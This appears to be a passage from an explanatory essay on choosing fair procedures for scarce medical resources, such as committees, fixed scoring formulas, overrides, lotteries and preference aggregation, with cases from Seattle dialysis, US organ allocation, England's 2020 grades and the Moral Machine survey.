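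These figures leave out discussion, which can make groups less predictable. Cass Sunstein and colleagues reported about 20 experiments in which mock jurors decided how much a defendant should pay as punishment. According to Feigenson's *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, the jurors started from shared intuitions about how badly the defendant had behaved, but deliberation made the awards larger and more variable.

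Nobody can prove to B that the panel was right, so the panel has to show that it was fair. A famous panel in the history of kidney treatment failed to do this.

### The Seattle committee

In 1960 Belding Scribner, a doctor in Seattle, devised a tube that let patients with failed kidneys use a dialysis machine repeatedly. Until then, such patients had died within weeks. A treatment centre with three machines opened in January 1962, and keeping one patient alive cost $15,000 a year. The county medical society appointed seven unpaid, anonymous citizens to choose among the patients doctors considered medically suitable. The journalist Shana Alexander (1962) described them in *Life* magazine as a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labour leader and a surgeon.

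The doctors gave the members little guidance beyond advising them to turn away children and people over 45. The members seriously considered drawing straws. Instead, they restricted treatment to residents of Washington state, whose taxes had helped pay for the research. They also agreed to weigh each patient's age, sex, marital status, dependants, income, wealth, emotional stability, education, occupation and future potential.

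Alexander reconstructed one meeting from the members' memories. The committee had five candidates for two places. One was a housewife who would have had to move to Seattle, which her husband couldn't afford. One committee member pointed out that two of the candidates, a chemist and an accountant, had the best education. The surgeon took a businessman's church work as a sign of character. The labour leader thought a widow with three children would find a new husband more easily than a widow with six. After an hour and a half, the committee chose the businessman and an aircraft worker with six children.

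*What Scribner Wrought* (Sanford, 2009) recounts the best-known attack on this process, a 1967 article by David Sanders and Jesse Dukeminier. They accused the committee of measuring people by middle-class suburban values and warned that the region was no place for "a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys". They did not know which selection method was best, but they preferred every alternative they considered, including a lottery, to comparing patients' social worth.

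The committee turned away fewer people than its reputation suggests. Christopher Blagg, a former director of the centre, estimates that it considered 80 suitable patients between 1962 and 1967 and accepted 60, according to University of Washington Magazine's *UW dialysis innovation remains a life-saving loophole*. A doctor deciding alone might not have been fairer. *Harveian Oration 2025* quotes no written criteria from the Royal Free Hospital in London, which chose 13 early patients, but reports that one of its specialists later counted a stable marriage, a home of one's own, private transport and sufficient income among the things that made someone suitable. Seattle's committee probably attracted more criticism partly because people could read about its work.

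The committee stopped choosing patients in 1971, when state funding, private insurance and donations could pay to treat every suitable patient. On 30 October 1972 President Nixon signed a law that extended Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, to most Americans with permanent kidney failure. The cost rose from $229 million for about 16,000 patients in 1974 to $23.9 billion for 437,000 patients in 2007. Public money removed most of the choice about dialysis by buying more machines, but it could not do the same for transplants, so A and B still compete for one kidney.

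### Why juries need not explain themselves

In *Tragic Choices* (1978), the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt examined decisions in which every way of dividing a scarce good violates something a society claims to value. They separated how much of the good to provide from who gets it. When Congress agreed in 1972 to pay for nearly everyone's dialysis, it settled how much to provide, and the question of who should get it largely disappeared.

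Where scarcity remains, no method of allocation is satisfactory for long. According to the Kirkus review of *Tragic Choices*, Calabresi and Bobbitt found markets, political bodies, lotteries and custom each untenable alone, so societies mix them and move from one to another. Calabresi and Bobbitt also explained the appeal of a jury, whose members come from the community, decide one case and go home without having to give reasons. An acquittal doesn't reveal whether the jurors doubted the evidence or disliked the law. Similarly, a jury choosing between patients could save one without the state declaring that a parent's life is worth more than a childless person's.

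This has advantages in a society that can't agree on such a declaration. But silence also protects prejudice, because nobody can tell whether a patient was turned down for a good reason or a bad one. Seattle's committee was like a jury in some ways, and the public reaction came after its members described their reasoning to a journalist. People who defend silent juries have to explain why citizens should accept decisions made for reasons they would reject if they heard them.

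Tragic choices are also hard on the people who make them. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) describes three ways of coping: people persuade themselves that the choice isn't tragic, delegate it, or make it and live with the consequences. All three occurred in Seattle. The banker told Alexander that the committee was only "picking guinea pigs" for an experiment, but admitted this was a rationalisation. The doctors delegated the choice to the committee. The minister said that if he met a man he had voted against, he would tell him his reasons.

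Danaher argues that it is sometimes better to delegate such choices to a machine, because this spares people some of the psychological and moral burden. This helps the doctors and the committee, but it doesn't help the patient who loses out and would no longer have anyone like the minister to ask.

### What a fair panel needs

Health systems often use a standard that the philosopher Norman Daniels and the physician James Sabin called "accountability for reasonableness". *Who decides who goes first?* explains that under this standard, the reasons for limiting care should be public, and fair-minded people should be able to agree that they are relevant. Patients also need a way to appeal, and the institution should revise its criteria when it learns more. For a panel choosing between A and B, the standard affects who sits on the panel, how the patients take part, and what happens after the vote.

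A medical society that appoints citizens it trusts is likely to choose people who resemble its own members. Six of Seattle's seven were men, and critics complained that middle-class people were choosing others like themselves. Random selection from the public, adjusted for age, sex and income, would be harder to manipulate. But a random panel of 11 would usually include nobody who had ever needed dialysis, so it would need either reserved places for people who had or testimony from them.

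Patients can't vote on their own case, but they can help write the criteria. In South Africa's Western Cape, the public health system can't provide dialysis to everyone who needs it. *Use of the ‘Accountability for Reasonableness’ Approach to Improve Fairness* describes how a team there drafted dialysis guidelines with kidney patients, laypeople, lawyers, ethicists and social workers. Under the guidelines, which the provincial government adopted, the methods are public and decisions can be appealed. The guidelines still take some social factors into account.

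A broad group can write criteria that a narrow one then applies. *Disparities in dialysis allocation* describes the committee that assessed patients at Groote Schuur, a state hospital in Cape Town, between 2008 and 2012. Its members were the referring doctor, a social worker, at least two kidney specialists, nursing staff and the hospital's medical manager. The hospital had 148 treatment places, plus four for patients with hepatitis B. The committee relied on information from the referring doctor and the social worker, so their accounts of a patient could matter as much as the vote.

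Alexander noticed the same weakness in Seattle, where some doctors wrote better case histories than others. The housewife on the committee wished she could meet the patients. A meeting would reduce the advantage of having an eloquent doctor, but it would help patients who were eloquent themselves. If an AI system wrote every summary, the style would be more even, but all the members would depend on what one system included. It would be safer to give members the original records and have them write down a provisional vote before they talk.

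Ordinary citizens can give reasons. *Developing and applying a deductive coding framework* treats giving reasons as one of the goals of a citizens' jury, and cites jurors who opposed looking for undiagnosed dementia, explaining that effective treatments were lacking and that a diagnosis, especially a mistaken one, could do emotional harm. Reasons also make an appeal possible, since B can't easily challenge a bare vote. But if a kidney will be useless in a day, an appeal may come too late for B and help only later patients.

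### Which decisions are rare enough?

Seattle's committee had weeks to choose. *What if some patients are more “important” than others?* points out that doctors allocating ventilators may have hours or minutes. It suggests that digital technology could now bring a committee together fast enough, but notes that health experts have other urgent duties in a crisis. The number of cases is as great an obstacle to using a committee as the deadline. American hospitals transplant roughly 20,000 kidneys a year from deceased donors, more than 50 a day, and each kidney has many possible recipients.

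Sharing the work among many panels would create inconsistency. Abramson cites David Schkade and colleagues, who complain that unpredictable juries often treat people in similar situations differently. A panel can reduce this by following its own earlier decisions, but the more closely it follows them, the more it resembles a rule and the less it can respond to the particular patient.

Panels are also open to influence. The lawyer in Seattle asked what the committee should do if a rich person offered to finance the whole programme in return for a place for one candidate. The other members would not consider it, but a committee short of money might. Expert advisers can influence a panel without offering it anything. Seattle's doctors recommended the age limits, sat in on the meetings and decided which patients the committee considered.

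Blame is harder to assign when seven people vote in secret. The surgeon told Alexander that he slept better after a committee decision than after deciding about one of his own patients. That may have made the work bearable, but it also suggests that he felt less responsible. A panel could record each member's vote and require its chair to sign the reasons and answer questions about them, though some people would then refuse to serve.

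A panel is practical when there are tens or hundreds of cases a year, they can wait at least several days, and they differ in ways that a form doesn't capture. A panel that met weekly and considered five candidates each time, the number in the Seattle meeting that Alexander reconstructed, would decide about 250 cases a year. That would be enough for places in a small trial of a scarce treatment or requests for exceptions to a hospital's usual rules, but not for a large employer's job applications or a bank's loans. For those, a panel could examine a sample of decisions or help write the rules, but something else would have to decide the individual cases.

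## What does it mean to fix a decision algorithm in advance?

When there are too many cases for a panel, a formula can decide them. People who want this usually want the formula to be "fixed", which can mean at least three things. The rules may be public. The system may be unable to change itself, so that the same rules apply to next year's patients as to this year's unless people decide otherwise. Or people may be forbidden to override it in a particular case. A fully fixed decision algorithm has all three properties, but many real systems have only one or two.

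### Readable, unchanging and binding

Each of these imaginary hospital systems lacks one of the properties:

| System | Can people read the rules? | Does it stay the same until people change it? | Must staff follow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A published points formula from which doctors may depart | Yes | Yes | No |
| A published points formula that recalculates its own weights every month | Yes | No | Yes |
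| A neural network that its developers have frozen | No | Yes | Yes |

A neural network is a machine-learning system whose behaviour depends on a huge number of numerical settings, which training adjusts. Freezing the network stops this adjustment. Even if the hospital then published every setting, patient B wouldn't learn why the network chose A. The law professor Coglianese explains in *Law and Empathy in the Automated State* (2023) that such systems find their own patterns in data and, unlike older statistical methods, don't attribute a result to particular variables. Freezing a model also doesn't guarantee the same answer each time, because many language models choose their words partly at random. A hospital that rents a model over the internet also depends on the supplier not to replace it.

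Coglianese doesn't think this should stop government agencies from using such systems. An inspector who fines a company for storing food too warm doesn't have to explain how a thermometer works, but only show that it is accurate. Similarly, an agency could state what its algorithm is for and show that it does the job at least as well as officials do. That is a reasonable test for a survival forecast, but not for the choice between A and B, which has no correct answer to check the algorithm against. For a contested decision, people need to be able to read the rule, or at least the part that weighs one value against another.

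### One number chooses between A and B

That part can be very short. Suppose a hospital gives the kidney to the patient with the higher score, where

score = *w* × years waited + (1 − *w*) × years gained

The value weight *w* is a number between 0 and 1. If *w* is 1, the formula is a queue, and if *w* is 0, only the years of life gained count. A has waited 2 years and would gain 15, and B has waited 7 years and would gain 7, so

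A's score = 2*w* + 15(1 − *w*) = 15 − 13*w*

B's score = 7*w* + 7(1 − *w*) = 7

B scores 7 whatever the weight, because B's two figures happen to be the same.

| *w* | A's score | B's score | Who gets the kidney |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.5 | 7 | A |
| 0.6 | 7.2 | 7 | A |
| 0.7 | 5.9 | 7 | B |

The scores are equal when 15 − 13*w* = 7, which gives *w* = 8/13, or about 0.62. At that weight a year of waiting counts 1.6 times as much as a year of life, so B's five extra years of waiting balance A's eight extra years of life. Two people who agree on every medical fact will give the kidney to different patients if one sets *w* at 0.6 and the other at 0.63. Setting *w*, by a vote or in any other way, is therefore the moral decision, and the algorithm does only arithmetic after that.

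Designing the formula also involves moral decisions. This one counts the tenth year of waiting the same as the first, and it leaves out dependants, which amounts to giving them a weight of zero. The result also depends on the forecast. If A were expected to gain 12 years instead of 15, the scores would be equal at *w* = 0.5, so someone who wants B to win can either dispute the forecast or argue for a higher weight.

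The United States has used a more elaborate formula of this kind to allocate lungs since 2023. *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, from HRSA, the federal health agency that oversees organ allocation, lists the weights. Out of 100 points, 25 were for how urgently a patient needed the transplant, 25 for expected survival after it, 25 for children and people who had donated an organ, and 15 for patients who are biologically hard to match. The last 10 were for "placement efficiency", which mainly means being close to the donor. In 2026 the network's board raised efficiency to 15 points and cut the other weights in proportion, so each 25 became about 23.6.

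Moving five of the 100 points to efficiency can change who gets the lungs. A very sick patient far from the donor might have 2 of the 10 points for efficiency and 60 of the 90 for everything else, while a less sick patient nearby has 7 and 54. Under the old weights, the distant patient comes first, by 62 to 61. If efficiency instead counts for 15 points, and both patients keep the same share of the points in each category, the nearby patient comes first, by 61.5 to 59.7.

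The board made the change as an emergency measure, and the new weights took effect before public comment closed on 3 July, according to HRSA's *May 2026 update* (2026). The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, objects that the network's own committee of lung specialists had unanimously opposed the change. Because the weights were public, patients could see exactly what they had lost, but publishing the weights did not give patients a say beforehand.

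### Rules and standards

Lawyers have long argued about when to settle such things in advance. They distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, from standards, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. The scoring formula is a rule, while an instruction to give the kidney to the patient with the stronger claim would be a standard. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that the two differ mainly in timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while courts decide much of what a standard requires afterwards. Rules therefore take more work to write and less to apply, so they suit situations that come up often.

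The best argument for a rule is equal treatment. Two patients with the same figures get the same score, whichever doctor is on duty. A rule also protects the people who apply it. If a hospital's biggest donor asks for a favour, the director can truthfully reply that nobody has the power to grant it. Conitzer adds that setting a policy in advance makes it easier to check for bias, because an auditor can examine the policy instead of guessing at the motives behind each decision.

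Coglianese argues that automation can strengthen democratic control. A legislature that delegates a programme to thousands of officials can't be sure that they will all pursue its aims instead of their own. An algorithm also needs its aim stated in precise mathematical terms, which may push lawmakers to say more clearly what they want. A law that requires hospitals to allocate kidneys "fairly and efficiently" doesn't specify *w*. The formula can't run until somebody sets it, and unfortunately that may be a programmer instead of the legislature.

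But the people who write a rule can't foresee every case. A speed limit of 50 is too low for an ambulance and too high on ice. The kidney score has no entry for B's disabled husband, and if a committee adds one, the next patient will have some other circumstance nobody thought of.

When a rule is public, people also know which figures to change, so they can manipulate a formula they can't bribe by falsifying its data. In 2012 German investigators found that, although the liver allocation formula worked as written, doctors at several transplant centres had reported false information about their patients, such as dialysis that never took place, to move them up the waiting list.

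Rules also go out of date. American kidney allocation uses a score that forecasts how long each donated kidney will last. The original version was based on transplants from 1995 to 2005, and it gave a kidney a worse score if the donor had hepatitis C or was Black. Drugs can now cure hepatitis C, and doctors published successful trials of transplanting kidneys from infected donors in 2017, but the national transplant network did not remove the two factors until October 2024. *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* (He, Thomas and Reed, 2026) reports that in the following year, the number of kidneys in the best-rated fifth rose from 16 to 170 for donors with hepatitis C and from 300 to 711 for Black donors. Since A has priority only for the best-rated kidneys, the same kidney could have gone to B in September 2024 and to A in November.

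Before the rule changed, surgeons may already have been allowing for the score's errors when they decided whether to accept a kidney, according to evidence cited by He and colleagues. But discretion can also let an old rule keep influencing decisions after it has been replaced. After the change, hospitals used 73% of Black donors' kidneys in the largest quality band, down from 79%, and the researchers suspect that some hospitals still judge by the old assumptions. The mix of kidneys in that band also changed, so this explanation isn't certain.

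### Should a rule update itself?

A system that retrained itself every month might have dropped the hepatitis C penalty years earlier. In Skeptic's *Can We Trust AI to Make Decisions?* (2024), Urs Gasser and Viktor Mayer-Schönberger explain that for most of the twentieth century, programmers wrote the rules of an AI system explicitly, which made it transparent but static. Machine learning derives the rules from data, so in principle they can change as the world does.

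Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger doubt that this advantage lasts. On their view, a self-updating system can become a fixed rule that nobody chose, because as more people follow a machine's advice, the new data increasingly record the machine's own choices. A system that always gives the longest-lasting kidneys to younger patients, for example, will collect almost no evidence about how older patients would do with them, so a mistake would probably go undetected. Similarly, a system that compared the first steam engines with horses would have kept the horses, because the engines were less efficient.

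The argument for updating applies only to forecasts, because no survival data could show that *w* ought to be 0.7. If a system raised *w* from 0.6 to 0.7 by itself, A would lose the kidney even though nobody had decided that waiting should count for more. A hospital could sensibly update its forecasts on a published schedule, after testing, and keep *w* the same until people vote to change it.

French constitutional law makes a similar distinction. In June 2018 the Constitutional Council, which reviews French legislation, ruled that public authorities may not decide an individual's case solely with an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the control and approval of the people responsible for it. Those people must be able to explain to the individual, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm worked in that case. If secrecy law prevents authorities from disclosing the algorithm's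 general principles, they may not rely on it alone. The individual can also appeal, and an algorithm alone may not decide the appeal.

The French rules require a decision algorithm to be readable and under human control, but don't allow it to be completely binding. They permit machine learning if officials approve each new version before using it. They apply only when the algorithm is the sole basis of the decision, so an authority can avoid them by adding a human reviewer, as it can with the European privacy rule.

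### Setting a weight to zero

Germany has taken another approach with self-driving cars by forbidding certain considerations. In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the transport ministry published 20 rules, one of which prohibits cars from distinguishing between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition when an accident is unavoidable. A 2021 law made a version of this binding. It requires a driverless car to put human life ahead of everything else, and if the car can't avoid endangering one person or another, it must not weigh them by personal characteristics.

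In the scoring formula, this sets some weights to zero and leaves the others open. The commission thought that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. It also accepted cars that keep learning, as long as this made them safer and did not undermine the rules. Zero is easier to agree on than other numbers, since people who would never agree on how much more a child's life should count than a pensioner's may accept that a car shouldn't compare them. Choosing zero is still a value judgement, and many people reject it. Most participants in the Moral Machine survey preferred to spare the young, and American kidney allocation openly counts age.

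The prohibition is hard to check in a car driven by a neural network. The network may have no setting for age but still brake later for children because it detects them less reliably. Testers would have to show it pairs of scenes that differ only in the person on the road.

### The grades that England took back

England's exam results in 2020 show how a rule can work as specified and still fail. The government cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic and asked the regulator, Ofqual, to award grades broadly in line with previous years. Teachers submitted a predicted grade for each student and ranked the students in every subject. For most classes, Ofqual's algorithm did not use the predicted grades. It calculated how many of each grade the school should get, mainly from the school's results in the previous three years and its current students' earlier exam results, and assigned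 them in the order of the teachers' rankings.

A brilliant student at a school where nobody had recently earned a top grade was therefore very unlikely to get one. The method was unreliable for small classes, so students in very small ones received their teachers' grades, which tended to help private schools. When the A-level results came out on 13 August, about 39% of grades were lower than the teachers had predicted. Students protested, and four days later the government withdrew the algorithm and gave everyone the higher of the teacher's grade and the algorithm's. About 38% of the final grades were A or A*, compared with about 25% in 2019.

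The algorithm didn't change itself, and students had almost no way to get an exception because they couldn't appeal against their teachers' rankings. But the method was less public than it should have been. Ofqual consulted on the principles in April but published the full method only on results day, when nobody could object to the weights without also objecting to their own grade.

Whether a rule treats people equally, as defenders of rules promise, depends on which facts it takes into account. Ofqual's algorithm treated 2020 students as a group much like the previous year's, but it treated equally able students at different schools differently. Using teachers' predictions also had a drawback, because they were generous, and the government had reason to want grades to be comparable from year to year. But students had never agreed that this comparability should count for more than their own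 work. Because there was hardly any way to correct individual results, people pressed for the whole rule to be dropped, and ministers overrode it for everybody at once.

### A list that people stopped following

In American organ allocation, the rules are public and stable but haven't been binding in practice. When a kidney becomes available, a computer ranks the eligible patients, and one of 55 regional procurement organisations offers the kidney down the list. The organisation can also abandon the list, offer the kidney to a hospital it expects to accept, and let that hospital choose any of its own patients. This was meant to be a rare way to save organs that would otherwise be wasted. In 2018, about 1 in 45 transplanted organs were allocated out of sequence, according to He and colleagues, and by 2024 it was nearly 1 in 5.

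Yu, Husain and colleagues (2026), in *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort*, counted 328 such kidneys in 2020 and 4,595 in 2024, when they made up 22.6% of all kidney transplants from deceased donors. The organisations also gave up on the list much sooner, typically at about the 466th patient in 2020 and about the 29th in 2024.

To test whether poor organs explained this, Yu and colleagues looked at 4,313 donors who had one kidney allocated in sequence and the other out of sequence. Two kidneys from one donor are usually of similar quality, so the comparison removes most differences between donors. The patients who received the out-of-sequence kidneys were more likely to have private insurance (29% against 23%) and a college degree. Those already on dialysis had typically spent 2.7 years on it, compared with 4.7 years for dialysis patients who received the in-sequence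 kidneys. The two groups survived about equally well. In effect, the departures lowered the weight on waiting time without any committee's approval, which disadvantaged patients like B.

The organisations had reason to hurry because regulators judge them partly by how many of their organs end up in patients, and more than a quarter of the kidneys recovered in the US still go unused. Yu and colleagues studied only transplanted kidneys, so their data can't show how many more would have gone unused if everyone had kept to the list. Their co-author Joel Adler accepts in an interview, *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?* (Yu, 2026), that there is little debate about the need for some kind of rescue route, but nobody had defined when to use it.

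The government began to respond in 2025. That August it launched a public dashboard of out-of-sequence transplants, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*. HRSA also set up a working group and began producing compliance reports on all 55 organisations, according to its *A Year in Review* (2026). The group has drafted a definition of an "offer", measures to improve compliance, and a faster procedure for kidneys that are hard to place. The faster procedure would write the exception into the rules, so people would decide that in advance too. HRSA's *July 2026 update* (2026) announces plans for a regulation that would let the health secretary enforce critical allocation policies directly for the first time.

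Departures have fallen, though they remain common. He and colleagues found that 16.8% of transplanted kidneys went out of sequence in the year to October 2025, down from 20.2% the year before. The share fell from 8.0% to 5.6% for the best-rated kidneys but stayed at about 30% for the worst-rated. This roughly fits the hoped-for return to using the exception for hard-to-place organs. He and colleagues caution that several policies changed at about the same time, so nobody can tell which of them worked.

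### Overriding by supermajority

Letting only a supermajority overrule a formula, as Conitzer proposes, could correct its worst results without making overrides easy.

Suppose a panel of nine reviews 10,000 decisions, of which 100 are clearly wrong. Each member votes to overturn a wrong decision 80% of the time and a sound one 20% of the time, and the members' mistakes are independent.

| Votes needed to override | Wrong decisions overturned, out of 100 | Sound decisions overturned, out of 9,900 |
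|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 98 | 194 |
| 7 of 9 | 74 | 3 |

A simple majority catches nearly every wrong decision but overturns about twice as many sound ones. Requiring seven votes misses a quarter of the wrong decisions but leaves almost all the sound ones alone, and anyone bribing the panel has to buy more votes.

The higher threshold also mostly leaves ordinary disagreements about values to the formula that people agreed on, while letting the panel overturn it when nearly everyone sees a mistake. Suppose the formula chooses A, and 60% of the public would have chosen B. A panel of nine random citizens would overturn the choice 73% of the time by simple majority, but only 23% of the time if it needed seven votes. The drawback is that three members can block the panel from overturning a bad decision.

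A donated kidney would deteriorate while nine people read two patients' files. The American lung allocation system avoids this delay by considering exceptions before an organ is available. A review board can approve extra points for a patient whose score doesn't reflect their condition, and the computer then ranks that patient with everybody else. The board doesn't know who will lose a place as a result, which also makes favouritism harder.

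### Lotteries between near-equals

At *w* = 0.6, A scores 7.2 and B scores 7. A difference of 0.2 seems too small to decide who gets a kidney, especially when the forecast could be wrong by years. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* that a lottery is often fairer. They rely on the philosopher John Broome, who held that fairness requires us to take account of people's claims to a scarce good. A slightly stronger claim doesn't cancel a weaker one. Since only one patient can have the kidney, the best way to respect both claims is to give each patient a chance in proportion to the strength of their claim.

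With scores of 7.2 and 7, A's chance would be 7.2/14.2, or about 51%. Raising *w* from 0.6 to 0.63 would lower it to 49%, whereas under the ranking A would lose the kidney. A lottery therefore makes it less important to get *w* exactly right. But it requires scores that measure how strong each claim is, not just which is stronger. For example, at *w* = 0, A scores 15 and B 7, so A's chance is 68%. Adding 10 points to every patient's score would leave the ranking unchanged but cut A's chance to 60%.

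Jain and colleagues give the example of two patients whose chances of surviving with the kidney are 0.51 and 0.49. It seems wrong to give the second patient no chance of getting it. But the philosopher Brad Hooker objected to Broome that weighted lotteries can be grossly unfair when claims are very unequal. If the chances are 0.99 and 0.01, the second patient will occasionally win the lottery, and the first will miss out on a kidney that would almost certainly have worked.

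The two lotteries lose the same number of lives on average. If the stronger patient's chance of survival is *p* and the weaker patient's is 1 − *p*, a weighted lottery lowers the expected survival rate by (1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1). That comes to 0.0098 whether *p* is 0.99 or 0.51, or about one extra death for every 100 kidneys. The loss is largest, at 0.125, when the chances are 0.75 and 0.25. Hooker's objection must therefore be about the unfairness of the rare bad draw, because the average loss is the same as in the case where a lottery seems right.

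Jain and colleagues respond with a partial lottery. Suppose 200 people apply for 50 places on a training scheme. The 25 with the strongest claims get places, the next 50 enter a weighted draw for the other 25, and the remaining 125 get no place. The researchers tested this on Swiss records of unemployed people, trying to identify those who would still be out of work a year later. Choosing strictly by predicted risk was right about 63% of the time, and the partial lottery reduced this by only 0.8%. The loss was small because the predictions barely distinguished between people near the cut-off.

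The case for lotteries is even stronger when many institutions use similar software, because if every employer ranks applicants the same way, the same people lose everywhere. In one simulation by Jain and colleagues with at least three employers, a partial lottery that lowered expected performance by 2% cut the share of people rejected by all of them by more than 20%. Jain and colleagues don't want lotteries for every decision. A court, for example, has to decide whether each defendant is guilty, and defendants aren't competing for a limited number of acquittals. They also don't accept the inconsistency of human judges as a substitute for a lottery, because prejudice tends to make the same groups lose.

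A lottery can be fixed in all three senses even though nobody can predict the winner. The odds are public, they stay the same until people change them, and staff must accept the draw. The random number must come from a source the hospital can't control, or someone could repeat the draw until the patient they favoured won. Lotteries also produce some of the evidence that Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger fear machines will stop collecting, since a few patients would receive kidneys that the ranking would have given to someone else. These patients would all be near the cut-off, though, so the results would provide little evidence about patients far below it.

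## How can people choose a decision algorithm together?

In the scoring formula for patients A and B, the kidney goes to A if waiting counts for less than about 62% of the score, and to B if it counts for more. If the public is to set this weight, people who want different weights have to settle on one. Each person can name a weight, or judge imaginary cases and let software infer it from their answers. Either way, they need an aggregation rule, and the choice of rule can decide who gets the kidney.

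### Five people and one weight

Suppose five committee members want waiting time to count for 20%, 30%, 65%, 70% and 90% of the score. A gets the kidney if the committee uses the mean, 55%, but B gets it if the committee uses the median (the middle answer), 65%.

The two members who want low numbers pull the mean below 62% because it depends on how far apart the members' numbers are, whereas the median depends only on how many members are on each side of it. Three of the five members would give the kidney to B, so the median agrees with a majority vote on these two patients. It would also agree with the majority on any other pair, provided each member judged the pair by the weight they want.

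Exaggeration also affects the two rules differently. If the members who want 70% and 90% both say 100%, they raise the mean to 63% and B gets the kidney. The members who want low numbers can counter this by saying 0%.

| What the five members say | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 30, 65, 70, 90 | 55%, so A | 65%, so B |
| 20, 30, 65, 100, 100 | 63%, so B | 65%, so B |
| 0, 0, 65, 100, 100 | 53%, so A | 65%, so B |

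If the middle member also says 100%, the mean rises only to 60%. A then gets the kidney, even though three of the five members want B to have it and gave the highest possible answer.

When a group uses the median of its members' answers, members gain nothing by exaggerating. If the median is below 90%, a member who wants 90% but says 100% doesn't change it, because both answers are above it. That member could move the median only by giving an answer below it, which would push it further from 90%.

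People can vote on such weights in practice. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a procedure for dividing a budget among projects. Citizens first vote online on how much of the money should be allocated by individual votes and how much by a project's impact in several fields. They also vote on how much each field should count. The software allocates the money only after these votes. A hospital could also have people vote on weights before applying them, which would make it harder for people to pick a weight that suits a patient they already know.

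### When majorities go round in a circle

A committee may disagree about the principle before it gets as far as a number. Suppose its three members rank three principles as follows.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Sickest first | Greatest benefit | Longest wait |
| Economist | Greatest benefit | Longest wait | Sickest first |
| Patient | Longest wait | Sickest first | Greatest benefit |

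The doctor and the patient prefer "sickest first" to "greatest benefit". The doctor and the economist prefer "greatest benefit" to "longest wait". But the economist and the patient prefer "longest wait" to "sickest first". The majority preferences form a cycle in which every principle loses to another, so the committee has no consistent ranking even though each of its members does.

A cycle gives power to whoever sets the agenda. If the chair puts two principles to a vote and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins. A chair who favours "longest wait" can therefore get it chosen by putting the other two to a vote first.

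In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that a better voting rule can't remove this kind of problem altogether. Arrow considered rules that turn any possible set of individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking. When there are three or more options, no such rule meets all of these conditions:

- Unanimity. If everybody prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
- Independence. The collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, and not on where they place a third.
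- No dictator. There is nobody whose preferences always prevail.

Several of the projects below use the Borda rule, a sensible rule that can break the independence condition. With three options, each voter gives 2 points to their favourite, 1 to the next and 0 to the last. Suppose three people rank the patients A, B, C, and two people rank them B, C, A. Then A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2, so B wins. If patient C, who came last, leaves the list, the same five people choose A over B by three votes to two, so the kidney goes to A instead of B.

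Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out every reasonable way to choose together. It doesn't apply when there are only two options, where a majority vote works well. It also assumes that people may rank the options in any order. If everyone has a favourite weight and prefers numbers closer to it, majorities can't form a cycle, and the median is a reasonable winner. The theorem covers only rankings, so it doesn't exclude rules that also count how strongly people feel, although those give people a reason to exaggerate. It also doesn't establish how often cycles happen. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) concludes that people have to decide which conditions matter most for the decision at hand.

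### Models that vote for people

Few people know whether they want waiting time to count for 55% or 65%, but it is easier to choose between two patients. The Moral Machine, an online survey about self-driving cars, collected choices of this sort. Since it opened in 2016, visitors from 233 countries and territories have made forty million decisions on it, according to Behavioral Scientist's *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, an article by the team that built it. In each session, a visitor sees 13 dilemmas in which a car's brakes have failed and both of its possible paths will kill someone.

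Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, turned these answers into a system that can decide new cases. They used 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people, and their method has four steps:

1. People compare pairs of outcomes. Each outcome is a list of features, such as how many people die, who they are, and whether they were crossing legally.
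2. Software estimates a set of value weights for each person. The weights give each outcome a score, as in the kidney formula, and the software looks for weights that best explain that person's choices.
3. Software averages the 1.3 million sets of weights into one set.
4. When a new dilemma arises, the system scores the possible outcomes with the average weights and picks the highest.

The second step allows for inconsistent choices. In the model, a person whose weights give two outcomes scores of *s* and *t* picks the first with probability Φ(*s* − *t*), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. That probability is 50% when the scores are equal and about 84% when the first is one point higher.

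Conitzer and colleagues first suggested having a model of each person vote on every new case. Polling 1.3 million models would take too long when a car is about to crash, so Noothigattu and colleagues average the models beforehand. They tested this shortcut against an estimate of how the separate models would have voted under the Borda rule. The two agreed in 98.2% of cases with two possible outcomes and 95.1% of cases with ten.

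Those figures show that the average model is a good substitute for the individual models. They don't show whether the individual models are right about the people, because nobody knows how the 1.3 million visitors would have voted on the new cases. In a simulation with invented voters whose true weights the researchers knew, the models found the right winner 84.3% of the time with 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4% of the time with 100. The real visitors had made about 14 comparisons each.

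The result is not binding. The Moral Machine team says engineers should not code the public's answers directly into cars, partly because the visitors were volunteers interested in the technology and not a representative sample. The team would use the data to inform policymakers, for example when experts give contradictory advice. It thinks Germany's ethics commission gave such advice on whether a car may harm one person to spare several.

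### Weights for a kidney exchange

*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) applied a similar idea to kidney exchanges, in which patients swap willing but unsuitable donors. The researchers calculated a weight for each type of patient from the choices of the same 289 online workers whom Dickerson and colleagues later compared with language models.

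The software first finds the plans that give the most patients a transplant. It uses the weights only to break ties between them, so the public's preferences never reduce the number of transplants. This is a cautious way to introduce contested values, because people who reject the weights can still accept that more transplants are better. The software was a proof of concept, and no hospital had to follow the workers' answers.

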